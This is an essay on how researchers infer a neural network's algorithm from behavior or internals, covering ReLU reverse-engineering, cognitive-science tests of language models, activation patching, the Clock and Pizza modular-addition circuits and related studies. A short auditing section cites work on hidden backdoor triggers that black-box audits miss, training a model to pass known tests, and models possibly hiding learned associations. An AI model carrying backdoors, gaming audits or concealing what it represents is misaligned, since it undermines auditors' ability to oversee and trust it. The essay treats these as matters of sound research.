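Buller doubts that evidence about the time or other resources a task takes can favor one computational model over another unless each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. Response times measure a physical process, so if comparing two digits were a different kind of brain event on every occasion, a theory that counts comparisons would give us no reason to expect each one to take 38 milliseconds. Buller concludes that researchers have to study the procedure and the brain together.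 He is right that the inference assumes this correspondence, though results as regular as Sternberg's are some evidence for it. It would be strange for response times to fall on such a straight line if the physical events behind the comparisons had nothing in common.

### Recovering a network from its outputs

The outputs of a ReLU network, one class of neural network, can reveal nearly everything about its implementation. Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that someone who can freely query such a network can often work out its layers, units and weights. Each ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if positive or zero otherwise. The network's output changes at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off, and then the rate changes.

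Suppose a network with a single input x computes 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(x − 4). Its output is 0 until x reaches 1, then rises with a slope of 2 until x reaches 4, and with a slope of 5 after that. An experimenter who measured the output at closely spaced points would find that the slope increases by 2 at x = 1 and by 3 at x = 4, and could reconstruct both ReLU units from these changes.

No experiment could reveal which unit the builder listed first. Nor could one reveal how the builder divided the factor of 2 between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, because ReLU(2x − 2) always equals 2·ReLU(x − 1). The theorem leaves these reorderings and rescalings open, but they hardly amount to a different algorithm.

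When a network has many inputs, the points where its slope changes form surfaces. A first-layer unit switches on or off where a weighted sum of the inputs crosses a fixed value, so its surface is flat. A later unit's surface bends where it crosses the surface of a unit in an earlier layer, because the earlier unit switches on or off there. These bends therefore show which unit comes earlier, and the size of a bend gives the weight between the two units. Rolnick and Körding's procedure queries the network along long random lines, locates the points where the slope changes, and fits a flat surface around each one. If the surface is still flat far from that point, it belongs to the first layer. The procedure then follows the other surfaces to find their bends.

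In experiments, the procedure recovered the first layer very accurately in networks with two to four layers, including some trained to recognize handwritten digits. It also recovered all but a small fraction of the weights in the second layer of two-layer networks. Some weights cannot be recovered from outputs. For example, if one unit is always off when the next one is on, a small change to the weight between them does not change the output.

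These results don't contradict Moore or Anderson, because the theorem applies only to ReLU networks. An ordinary program could store a list of the regions and the formula for each, and give the same outputs without containing any such units. The experimenter must know that the system is a fully connected ReLU network, though not how many layers or units it has, and must be able to try any numerical input and read the output precisely. Every switch must also be detectable in the output, and the surfaces of connected units must cross. The theorem excludes a negligible set of networks with coincidental weights.

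A deployed language model meets almost none of these conditions. Attention multiplies activations by one another, so the output does not change at a constant rate between switches, and many models replace ReLU with smooth functions that have no sharp bends. Users can enter only whole tokens, so they can't try a point slightly to one side of "cat". They usually get back sampled text, or at best rounded probabilities for a few tokens, and Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that adding noise to the outputs defeats their method. Rolnick and Körding also expect the method to need somewhat more queries than there are weights to recover. For a model with a trillion weights, that would take more than 30 years at a thousand queries per second.

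Even complete success would only provide the weights, and the experimenter would still have to find out what algorithm they carry out.

### Psychological methods applied to language models

Researchers who study language models through their behavior don't need the exact weights. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) propose a research program that matches methods from cognitive science to Marr's three levels. The group includes the psychologist Thomas Griffiths, and much of the evidence comes from its members' own experiments.

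At the computational level, McCoy and colleagues start from the training objective. A model learns to predict the next token, so it should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. Their experiments, published in 2024, found this pattern in GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 percent if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. It decoded 51 percent of messages in a simple cipher when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely string of words. These figures may not hold for models released since.

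Such a gap could arise if GPT-4 combined a rough estimate of the number of letters with how often each number appears in text. Suppose that the estimate's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that 30 is ten times as common in text as 29. An estimate of exactly 29 favors 29 over 30 by a factor of about 1.65, but the difference in frequency favors 30 by a factor of 10, so the best guess is still 30. A system that worked like this would nearly always be right about lists of 30 and usually wrong about lists of 29.

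However, a system that counts perfectly but tends to write common numbers could make exactly the same mistakes. So could a system that never counts and judges the list's length from its general appearance. The result is evidence about the function GPT-4 computed, which wasn't simply counting, and about why training would produce that function. It rules out any algorithm that counts exactly and reports the count faithfully, but gives little reason to choose among the rest.

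Ku and colleagues also compare models with the rules of probability. For any two events, P(A) + P(B) should equal P(A and B) + P(A or B), but GPT-4's stated probabilities departed from this systematically, much as people's do. Its answers to repeated questions also varied most for events it rated as moderately likely. This would make sense if the model generated a few sample cases for each answer and gave the fraction that contained the event. With ten cases, the variance would be p(1 − p)/10, which is largest at p = 0.5. But any noisy process that produces a number between 0 and 1 has less room to vary near the ends of the scale, so the pattern is weak evidence for that algorithm.

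Visual search experiments provide more direct evidence about the algorithm. In experiments from 2024, vision-language models, which take images as well as text, easily found an object with a unique feature, such as a red shape among blue ones. When the target was instead defined by a combination of features, such as a red circle among red squares and blue circles, they became less accurate as the number of objects grew. They also sometimes reported a red circle when shown a red square and a blue circle. Ku and colleagues infer that the models represent color and shape separately and process many objects at once, so the features of different objects get mixed up.

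This inference is fairly persuasive because the errors depended on how many features the objects shared. A model that examined objects one by one and sometimes skipped one would also do worse with more objects, but shared features would have no obvious effect. We can't tell from this finding whether the confusion arises in the part of the model that encodes the image or in the language model that processes the result. The finding also doesn't rule out a serial search through descriptions in which color and shape are already mixed up.

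Researchers use similarity judgments to try to learn how a system organizes a set of items. They ask it to rate how similar each pair is, then use multidimensional scaling to place similar items close together. GPT-3 rated musical notes as less similar the further apart they were, except that similarity rose again at the octave. Scaling turned these ratings into a spiral, the same shape it produces from human judgments. GPT-4's ratings of colors produced something close to the color wheel.

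This result is striking for models trained mainly on text, and it shows that they had access to the relations among the items. But multidimensional scaling always produces a spatial picture, whatever the format of the data behind it. A model could have stored vectors arranged in a circle or facts such as "orange lies between red and yellow", and Anderson's argument about formats applies to this choice too.

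Ku and colleagues also adapted a test of unconscious bias. In the human version, people sort words and names as fast as they can, and researchers look for pairings they sort faster. GPT-4 instead had to assign words to "Julia" or "Ben". It often gave home, parent and wedding to Julia, and office, management and salary to Ben. But when asked directly whether women are bad managers, it answered cautiously and warned against stereotypes. The researchers suggest that safety training teaches models to hide their true representations and that indirect tests can expose those representations.

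The experiment does show that GPT-4 had learned associations between gender and work that its cautious answer didn't reveal. It is less clear whether GPT-4 was hiding anything. One underlying association may influence all its answers unless training suppresses it. Or GPT-4 may have learned to complete word-sorting exercises in one way and answer questions about women in another, in which case neither answer represents the model better than the other. The human test measures reaction times because people can control them less easily than their answers. The model's version instead measures a choice between names, which a developer could train directly.

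### Predicting answers without a mechanism

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether describing a model as having beliefs helps predict what it will do, leaving aside the mechanism. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. Each model answered 16 separate prompts per case, judging how likely something was in three of them and making a decision in the other 13.

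Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each decision, they assume that

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The values of α and β may differ between decisions, but β must be positive, so a stronger belief can only make "yes" more likely. With α = 2.2 and β = 1, for example, the model says "yes" half the time when z is 10 percent and nine times out of ten when z is 50 percent. These restrictions matter, because a single number could in principle encode any set of answers if the rule for decoding it were complicated enough.

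After estimating α and β from one set of cases, the researchers took new cases, worked out z from a model's probability judgments, and used it to predict the model's decisions, or did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and explained about 60 to 90 percent of the variance in the answers. The weaker models were much less predictable. Letting z consist of two numbers made no noticeable difference. For the best models, a single stated probability was over 90 percent as useful as all the other answers together.

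Some of the prompts posed the same decision in different words. One was an instruction to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least 10 percent. Another described missing a sick patient as nine times as bad as screening a healthy one. A third offered a bet that won nine points if the patient was sick and lost one otherwise. At probability p, the bet is worth 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1 points on average, so the answer to all three should be "yes" above 10 percent. Weaker models often accepted the bet only at a higher probability. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-4 had given inconsistent probabilities on a different test, but this result suggests that such inconsistencies have become less common.

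Smolin and Wilder describe their aim as purely predictive and grant that a skeptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. Their findings constrain the computational level because they describe how a model's answers to different questions about the same case fit together. One algorithm that would produce this pattern forms an estimate of the probability and uses it for every answer. Another assesses the case from scratch each time and reaches similar conclusions because the facts are the same. The second algorithm is plausible because every prompt repeated the details of the case and asked the model to reason before answering. Similarly, if sixteen well-trained doctors who had never met each answered one question about a patient, a single number per patient might fit their answers just as well.

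A further experiment does rule out one simple account, in which the weights fix an estimate for each case and only the wording of the answer varies. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in every area, then sampled five probability judgments after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in the judgments on a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before, so the model formed its estimate partly while writing. Predictions were generally less accurate when based on answers that followed a different piece of reasoning rather than the same one. They were still better than chance, so the same weights also led to similar judgments across attempts.

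## The argument for opening the model

Behavioral experiments can distinguish two algorithms only if someone has thought of both and found inputs on which they differ. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the algorithm directly, by examining a trained network's weights and activations to try to work out what it computes. They argue that examining a network's internals is the only way to settle which algorithm it runs, because networks with the same outputs can differ internally.

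### Why auditors want more than answers

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the practical case for opening the model to auditors, outsiders who check it for dangerous or unfair behavior. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs has to guess which of the countless possible inputs matter, and may well miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes what the model does. The auditor also can't study the parts of a system separately, so when a chatbot refuses a request, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter the developer added. And a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues compare testing a model only from the outside to judging software without reading or changing its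 code.

Auditors who have the weights can compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if some internal number changed slightly. They can use these gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. Both techniques are valuable, but they mainly produce better behavioral tests, because the auditor still judges the result by what the model writes. The claim that internals reveal the algorithm depends on studying the weights and activations themselves.

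Casper and colleagues illustrate that technique with an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. Outputs can reveal cases of pandering but can't show that there are none. The auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander if no classifier could predict from its activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, because a model can't act on a difference that its activations don't carry. But the activations of a capable model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly carry that information, whether or not the model panders. The auditor then has to find out whether the model uses the information, which the classifier can't show.

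### Access to brains and access to networks

Neuroscientists face the same problem with far poorer tools. The table compares what they can do with a living human brain to what a network's owner can do with the network.

| | Human brain | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A tiny share of 86 billion nerve cells, or averages over many thousands at once | Every activation, for any input |
| Intervention | Drugs, magnetic pulses, electrodes and accidental injuries, which usually affect many cells | Any number set to any value, with all the others left alone |
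| Repetition | The person remembers the last trial and gets tired | The same input again, from the same state |
| Copies | None | As many as needed, so that an altered copy can run beside the original |
| Retraining | Nobody can repeat a childhood | A new training run with one thing changed |
| History | Memories and scattered records | All the training data, and copies saved along the way, if the developer kept them |

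Better recording would have changed the old disputes in psychology. Townsend's serial and parallel processes produce identical response times, but anyone who could watch the processing directly would see whether work on the second item starts before work on the first is finished. Neural network researchers routinely collect the kind of physiological data that Anderson doubted anyone would get.

Repeated runs match slightly less exactly than the table suggests. Computers round numbers, so when chips add the same numbers in a different order, the result can differ slightly, and this occasionally changes the next token. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the hardware, the software and any random choices the same.

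Some companies publish the weights of capable models, and anyone who downloads these can record, intervene, repeat and copy, but usually can't see the training data. For the leading closed models, only the developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have everything in the right-hand column, and everyone else gets the access the developer allows. As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading private model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documentation. They propose "de facto white-box" access, which would let auditors run whatever analyses they like on the developer's computers but not copy the weights. They also suggest letting auditors work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites.

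### Interchange interventions

The basic experiment on a network's internals is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching. Suppose a researcher suspects that a network adds two-digit numbers by carrying, as the carry program does, and that a group of activations, L, holds the carried digit.

1. The researcher runs the network on a base input, 27 + 38. It answers 65.
2. The researcher runs it on a source input with no carry, 52 + 31. It answers 83. The researcher records the activations at L.
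3. The researcher runs 27 + 38 again but, when the computation reaches L, overwrites the activations there with the recorded ones. The later layers then continue as usual.
4. The researcher does the same to the proposed algorithm. If the carry program works on 27 + 38 with its carry variable set to 0, it writes down 5, adds 2 and 3, and returns 55.
5. The researcher checks whether the network now also answers 55, and repeats the procedure with many pairs of inputs. If both sums need a carry, the swap should change nothing.

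An answer of 55 would be striking because it is wrong for both sums. The network would have produced 83 if L held the finished answer, and 65 if L had no influence.

Recording alone could not show this. Suppose L is always active when the last digits add up to ten or more. The later layers may be using it as a carry, or L may be a by-product that no later layer uses. L may also respond to something that tends to accompany a carry, such as large digits. The intervention changes only L and keeps the input, the weights and all other activations before the later layers the same as in the first run, so the change to L must have caused any change in the answer. Medical researchers approximate this by assigning patients to treatments at random, because they can't hold everything else about a patient fixed.

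The experiment shows only that whatever the researcher copied makes the predicted difference, and L may also hold other things. If the answer stays at 65, another part of the network may have kept a second copy of the carry. Overwriting the network also puts it in a state that no real input produces, because 27 + 38 always has a carry. We may therefore learn little about normal operation from how the later layers respond.

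An ablation is a cruder intervention in which the researcher deletes part of a network's computation, for instance by setting some activations to zero. It can show that the part matters, but it provides less evidence about what the part represents.

### Addition modulo 113

The best-known success of this approach is the analysis of a small network that learned modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used 113 as the fixed number, so 50 + 80 gives 17. Their network was a transformer, the attention-based type of network used in language models, but it had only one layer.

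The team trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on the other pairs too, a delayed improvement that researchers call "grokking". The network therefore can't have been relying on memory alone, but any correct method of addition would give the same answers.

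From the weights and activations, the team worked out the following method.

1. The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. With k = 1, the number 50 sits at about 159.3 degrees on a circle, and 80 at 254.9 degrees.
2. It adds the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). In the example, the sum is 414.2 degrees. That is the same direction as 54.2 degrees, where 17 sits, so the wrapping-around happens by itself.
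3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.
4. It does this for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds the results to get the logit for c.

The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high sits next to the correct one on the circle and scores 0.998 instead of 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer is almost opposite the correct one and scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total, and the right answer scores 5.

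Nanda and colleagues first noticed that nearly everything in the network was periodic, meaning that it rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They describe this as only suggestive. The input vectors contained waves at six frequencies, but later parts of the network made significant use of only five, so a researcher who examined only the input vectors would have thought the network relied on a frequency that it hardly used.

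They then looked at the weights that turn the last set of activations into logits. These weights responded almost entirely to ten patterns of activation, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Measured along these patterns, the activations closely followed cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), as the proposed method requires. The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies with fitted coefficients, accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the logits.

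The team confirmed this with ablations, measuring the network's loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73, and the trained network's loss was 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, but removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the ten patterns in the final activations halved the loss, while removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. The team also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, and the network's accuracy did not change.

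The deletion results are much stronger evidence than any set of correct answers could provide. Anyone proposing a different account would have to explain why deleting everything outside the ten patterns improves the network's performance, while deleting those patterns ruins it.

The team also examined the network at different stages of training. The trigonometric method developed between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while performance on new pairs remained poor. Performance improved only afterwards, as training removed the remaining memorized answers. An investigator who tested only the network's answers around the 9,000th pass would have concluded that it had merely memorized its examples, when a general method was already largely in place.

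The weakest part of the account is step 2. Trigonometric addition requires multiplying cosines and sines, which ReLU units can't do directly. Nanda and colleagues showed that the products are present in the outputs of these units, and attributed them to attention and the ReLU units together. It was much less clear how the network produces them, and the next dispute was about this question.

### The Clock and the Pizza

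In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They called Nanda's method the Clock and reported that some networks answer just as perfectly using a different method, the Pizza. The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions instead of adding their angles.

The method is easiest to see on a clock face. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 4, since 7 + 9 = 16 and 16 o'clock is 4 o'clock. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 4 lie on the line through 2, the center and 8. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices,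 hence the name.

The network needs absolute values to treat opposite slices alike, and ReLU units can easily compute them. If t is the direction of the midpoint, |cos t| − |sin t| is within about 0.17 of cos 2t. This doubles the angle, which turns the midpoint's direction into the direction of the sum without multiplying the two inputs together.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 5 and 11 also add up to 4 on the clock face, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is the center too, although their sum is 10. The weakness is visible in the formulas for the score that each method gives to a possible answer c at one frequency:

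- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is 1 when a and b are equal and shrinks toward 0 as they approach opposite sides of the circle. A network can make up for this by using several frequencies, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measures. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares the effects of making the same small change to the vector for a and to the vector for b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the effects should be identical, giving a value of 100 percent. The Clock multiplies parts of one vector by parts of the other, so the effects generally differ.

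The other measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of the correct answers. It is the average spread of these logits among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by their spread over all pairs. The ratio should be close to 0 under the Pizza, where the difference largely determines the logit, and closer to 1 under the Clock, where the difference should be a poor predictor of the logit. In the table, the Clock network has ordinary attention, and the Pizza network has attention fixed at a constant.

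| Measure | Clock network | Pizza network | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | Answers |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 | Logits |
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% | Gradients at the input vectors |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 100% | 91.4% | The ability to edit weights |

An investigator could therefore tell these two networks apart without opening either, given the logits for all 3,481 pairs. Probabilities might also be enough, because the Pizza's extra factor narrows the gap between right and wrong answers too. This is an exception to the claim that only internals can distinguish algorithms that give the same answers. But an investigator would have to know the Pizza formula already to recognize a value of 0.17 as a sign of it, and a lookup table that stored suitable scores would produce the same value. The internal evidence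 rules out such a table. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the Pizza network's input vectors, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variance in all the logits, and the Clock formula for about 75 percent.

The team also trained networks with varying degrees of attention between fixed and ordinary. Networks with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza, and those with strong attention the Clock. The boundary between them was fairly sharp and moved as the networks became wider.

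However, only 34 percent of their successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and about 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study. The two named algorithms covered only a minority of the networks, even though the task was simple and every weight was available.

### When two algorithms count as one

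McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare the two to programs that search a network of connections in the same order, but store their to-do items differently, one in a linked list and the other in a queue.

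Their abstract algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it also leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5, it must be 3, 8 or 13, so it is 8, the only number on both lists. Exact remainders don't help with 113, because it is prime, but the network can do something similar. At frequency 14, answers that differ by 8 are neighbors on the circle, so neurons with that frequency narrow the answer down to a group such as c − 16, c − 8, c, c + 8 and c + 16. At frequency 42, neighbors differ by 35, so the group includes c − 35, c and c + 35, and only c is in both groups.

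The abstract account also makes predictions. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks roughly followed this pattern. With a modulus of 66, which does have factors, the networks favored frequencies that correspond to exact remainders, though they often learned only one of these alongside several others. But because the account covers every network, it leaves out some details. Unlike the Pizza formula, it doesn't predict that one network will give weak scores to numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

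The Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms by Buller's standard for strong equivalence, which requires a one-to-one match between intermediate states. After the Clock adds the angles, it is in the same state for every pair of inputs with the same sum. In the Pizza, the midpoints of those pairs lie at different distances from the center, so one Clock state corresponds to many Pizza states. The difference disappears if we describe both methods more coarsely, as turning numbers into angles, combining the angles at each frequency and adding up the scores. Access to the weights doesn't determine which level of detail to use, and Pylyshyn had the same trouble choosing one for human cognition.

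Opening the model should at least show which detailed method a given network uses, but researchers disagree about that too. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) claim that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. They downloaded the Clock network that Zhong's team had published and grouped its first set of neurons after the attention step by frequency. Within each group, two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation in the neurons' inputs. The points formed a filled disc, as expected from midpoints, rather than the ring expected under the Clock. The researchers found the same disc in most of the hundreds of other networks with ordinary attention that they examined.

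This is good evidence that the published network is not a pure Clock, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of network are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that neither of Zhong's measures always separates them, but their own statistical comparison showed a very strong difference in gradient symmetricity. They explain that ordinary attention performs a weak form of multiplication, so some neurons combine the disc pattern with a term that depends on the sum. By that explanation, the disputed network is mostly Pizza with some Clock mixed in. Both teams had all the network's weights, yet one called it a typical Clock and the other classed it with the Pizzas.

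Networks that use the same algorithm can also differ in how they implement it. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 from the same starting weights and the same data, varying only how training distributed its corrections among the neurons. Every network that learned to generalize used the same trigonometric method. Standard training concentrated the work in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer, while giving each neuron corrections of equal size spread it across the equivalent of 254. The networks with more widely spread work performed better when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The concentrated networks learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been nearly inactive.

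Which differences matter therefore depends on what we want to predict. Knowing the function a network computes is enough to predict its answers, and knowing whether it uses Clock or Pizza helps to predict which sums it will answer with the least confidence. Predicting the effects of damage or further training may also require knowing how many neurons carry out the steps.

### How far the analysis reaches in large models

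Researchers have found related methods in other small networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), an earlier study found that networks that had learned modular multiplication used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* analyzes such a network in terms of discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A method can evidently be hard to see in the weights until someone finds the right way to describe the numbers.

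Large language models are harder to analyze this way. Nanda's network had roughly 230,000 weights, and a model with a trillion has over four million times as many. The team could also run its network on every possible input and knew in advance what function it should compute. Even so, Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a lot of manual effort.

For larger models, researchers usually look for the circuit behind one behavior, meaning the part of the network that produces it. An early success was finding the circuit that GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Researchers have since traced part of how Anthropic's Claude adds numbers. Single neurons in large models tend to respond to many unrelated things, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that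 represents the activations as combinations of a few features that people can label more easily. By mid-2024, sparse autoencoders worked on models with billions of weights.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that methods for explaining models have lagged behind the models' abilities. They list incompleteness and poor scalability among the open problems, and note that sparse autoencoders can find different features when retrained from a different random start. So as of late 2026, researchers can give partial accounts of selected behaviors in large models, but nobody can set out a leading model's algorithm as Nanda and colleagues did for addition.

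Like behavioral tests, internal experiments on large models can cover only a sample of the possible inputs. Nanda and colleagues could check their account against all 12,769 inputs, but anyone who patches activations in a language model has to choose which prompts to use. A circuit that accounts for the model's behavior on a thousand short sums may not be the one the model uses when the same sums appear in a story about shopping.

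## The argument that full access still leaves the algorithm open

Someone can have every number in a system and still not understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would recover any of what engineers know about the MOS 6502 chip. This was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Engineers know how it works at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or adds numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that adds consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

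Jonas and Kording had better data on the chip than any neuroscientist has on a brain. An earlier team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and a simulator based on that wiring diagram could run games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which they treated as its three behaviors.

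They also disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, disabling any one of another 186 stopped exactly one game, and nearly half of the transistors made no difference to any game. The 186 transistors help with simple operations such as addition, and which games need them depends on which instructions each game runs, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor because disabling it stopped only that game.

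The other analyses also produced results that looked meaningful. Some transistors switched more often at certain levels of screen brightness, as cells in the visual system do, although the five that Jonas and Kording show had no direct role in setting the brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms like those of brain areas, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for inferring influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic, but for *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the opposite direction. Jonas and Kording also summarized the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and one followed its switching between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip adds.

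Jonas and Kording consider the objection that brains may suit these methods better than a chip does, because brains are analog, far more parallel, and the product of evolution. They grant the differences but see little reason to expect the methods to do better on brains, which also contain many parts that change how they respond to their inputs. They accept more of the objection that their experiments were crude. The games only started up and nobody played them, and damaging the chip would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one arithmetic operation. They also say they could have searched for adders if they had known to look for them.

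That last concession limits what the study shows about underdetermination. The chip has a correct description, which its wiring diagram supports, and the methods failed to find it. The only causal experiment was an ablation. Interchange interventions could have tested a guess that the chip had an adder, but the study didn't include any. For a trained network, though, nobody has an engineers' description to compare with a guess, and several guesses might pass every test.

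### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of a small network meet the field's usual criteria without a single error. They trained networks to compute simple logical functions such as XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were so small that the team could check every candidate explanation.

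Researchers usually search for an explanation in one of two ways, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what" and "what-then-where". In "where-then-what", researchers first look for a circuit that gives the same outputs as the whole network when everything else is removed, then interpret its parts, for instance by deciding that one unit computes AND and another OR. In "what-then-where", they start with a candidate algorithm and look for activations that behave like its variables, using interchange interventions to check each match.

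In one XOR network, the first strategy produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. For the second strategy, the team considered only two candidate algorithms but still found 159 minimal mappings (those with no unnecessary parts) that passed every interchange test.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest with the first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The team also found more than one explanation in a larger network that recognized handwritten digits.

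A network simple enough to work out by hand shows how such numbers arise. Suppose it has inputs a and b and three hidden units. P and P′ both compute ReLU(a + b), and Q computes ReLU(a + b − 1). The network's score is P/2 + P′/2 − 2Q, and it outputs 1 if the score is above 0.25.

| Inputs | P | P′ | Q | Score | Answer | Score without P′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
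| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Without P′, every score stays on the same side of 0.25, so P and Q alone are a perfect circuit. P′ and Q are also a perfect circuit, as is the whole network. The three circuits differ only in whether they include P, its copy P′, or both.

Each circuit also has several interpretations. P is above zero when at least one input is 1, so we can call it OR, and Q is above zero only when both are, so we can call it AND. The network then computes "OR but not AND". But we could also treat a zero in Q as "true", which makes Q NAND ("not both"), and the network then computes "OR and NAND". Since we can invert the label of either unit, a circuit of two units has at least four interpretations. These relabelings are small examples of the recoding that Anderson used against behavioral evidence, and the choice between them wouldn't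 matter to someone repairing the network. Counting them as separate explanations exaggerates how much we don't know.

Access to the internals does exclude some algorithms here that tests of the network's answers could not. For example, one algorithm for XOR computes "a but not b" and "b but not a", and returns 1 if either is true. This algorithm needs a state that differs between the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The network cannot be using it, because all three hidden units depend only on the sum a + b, which is 1 for both inputs.

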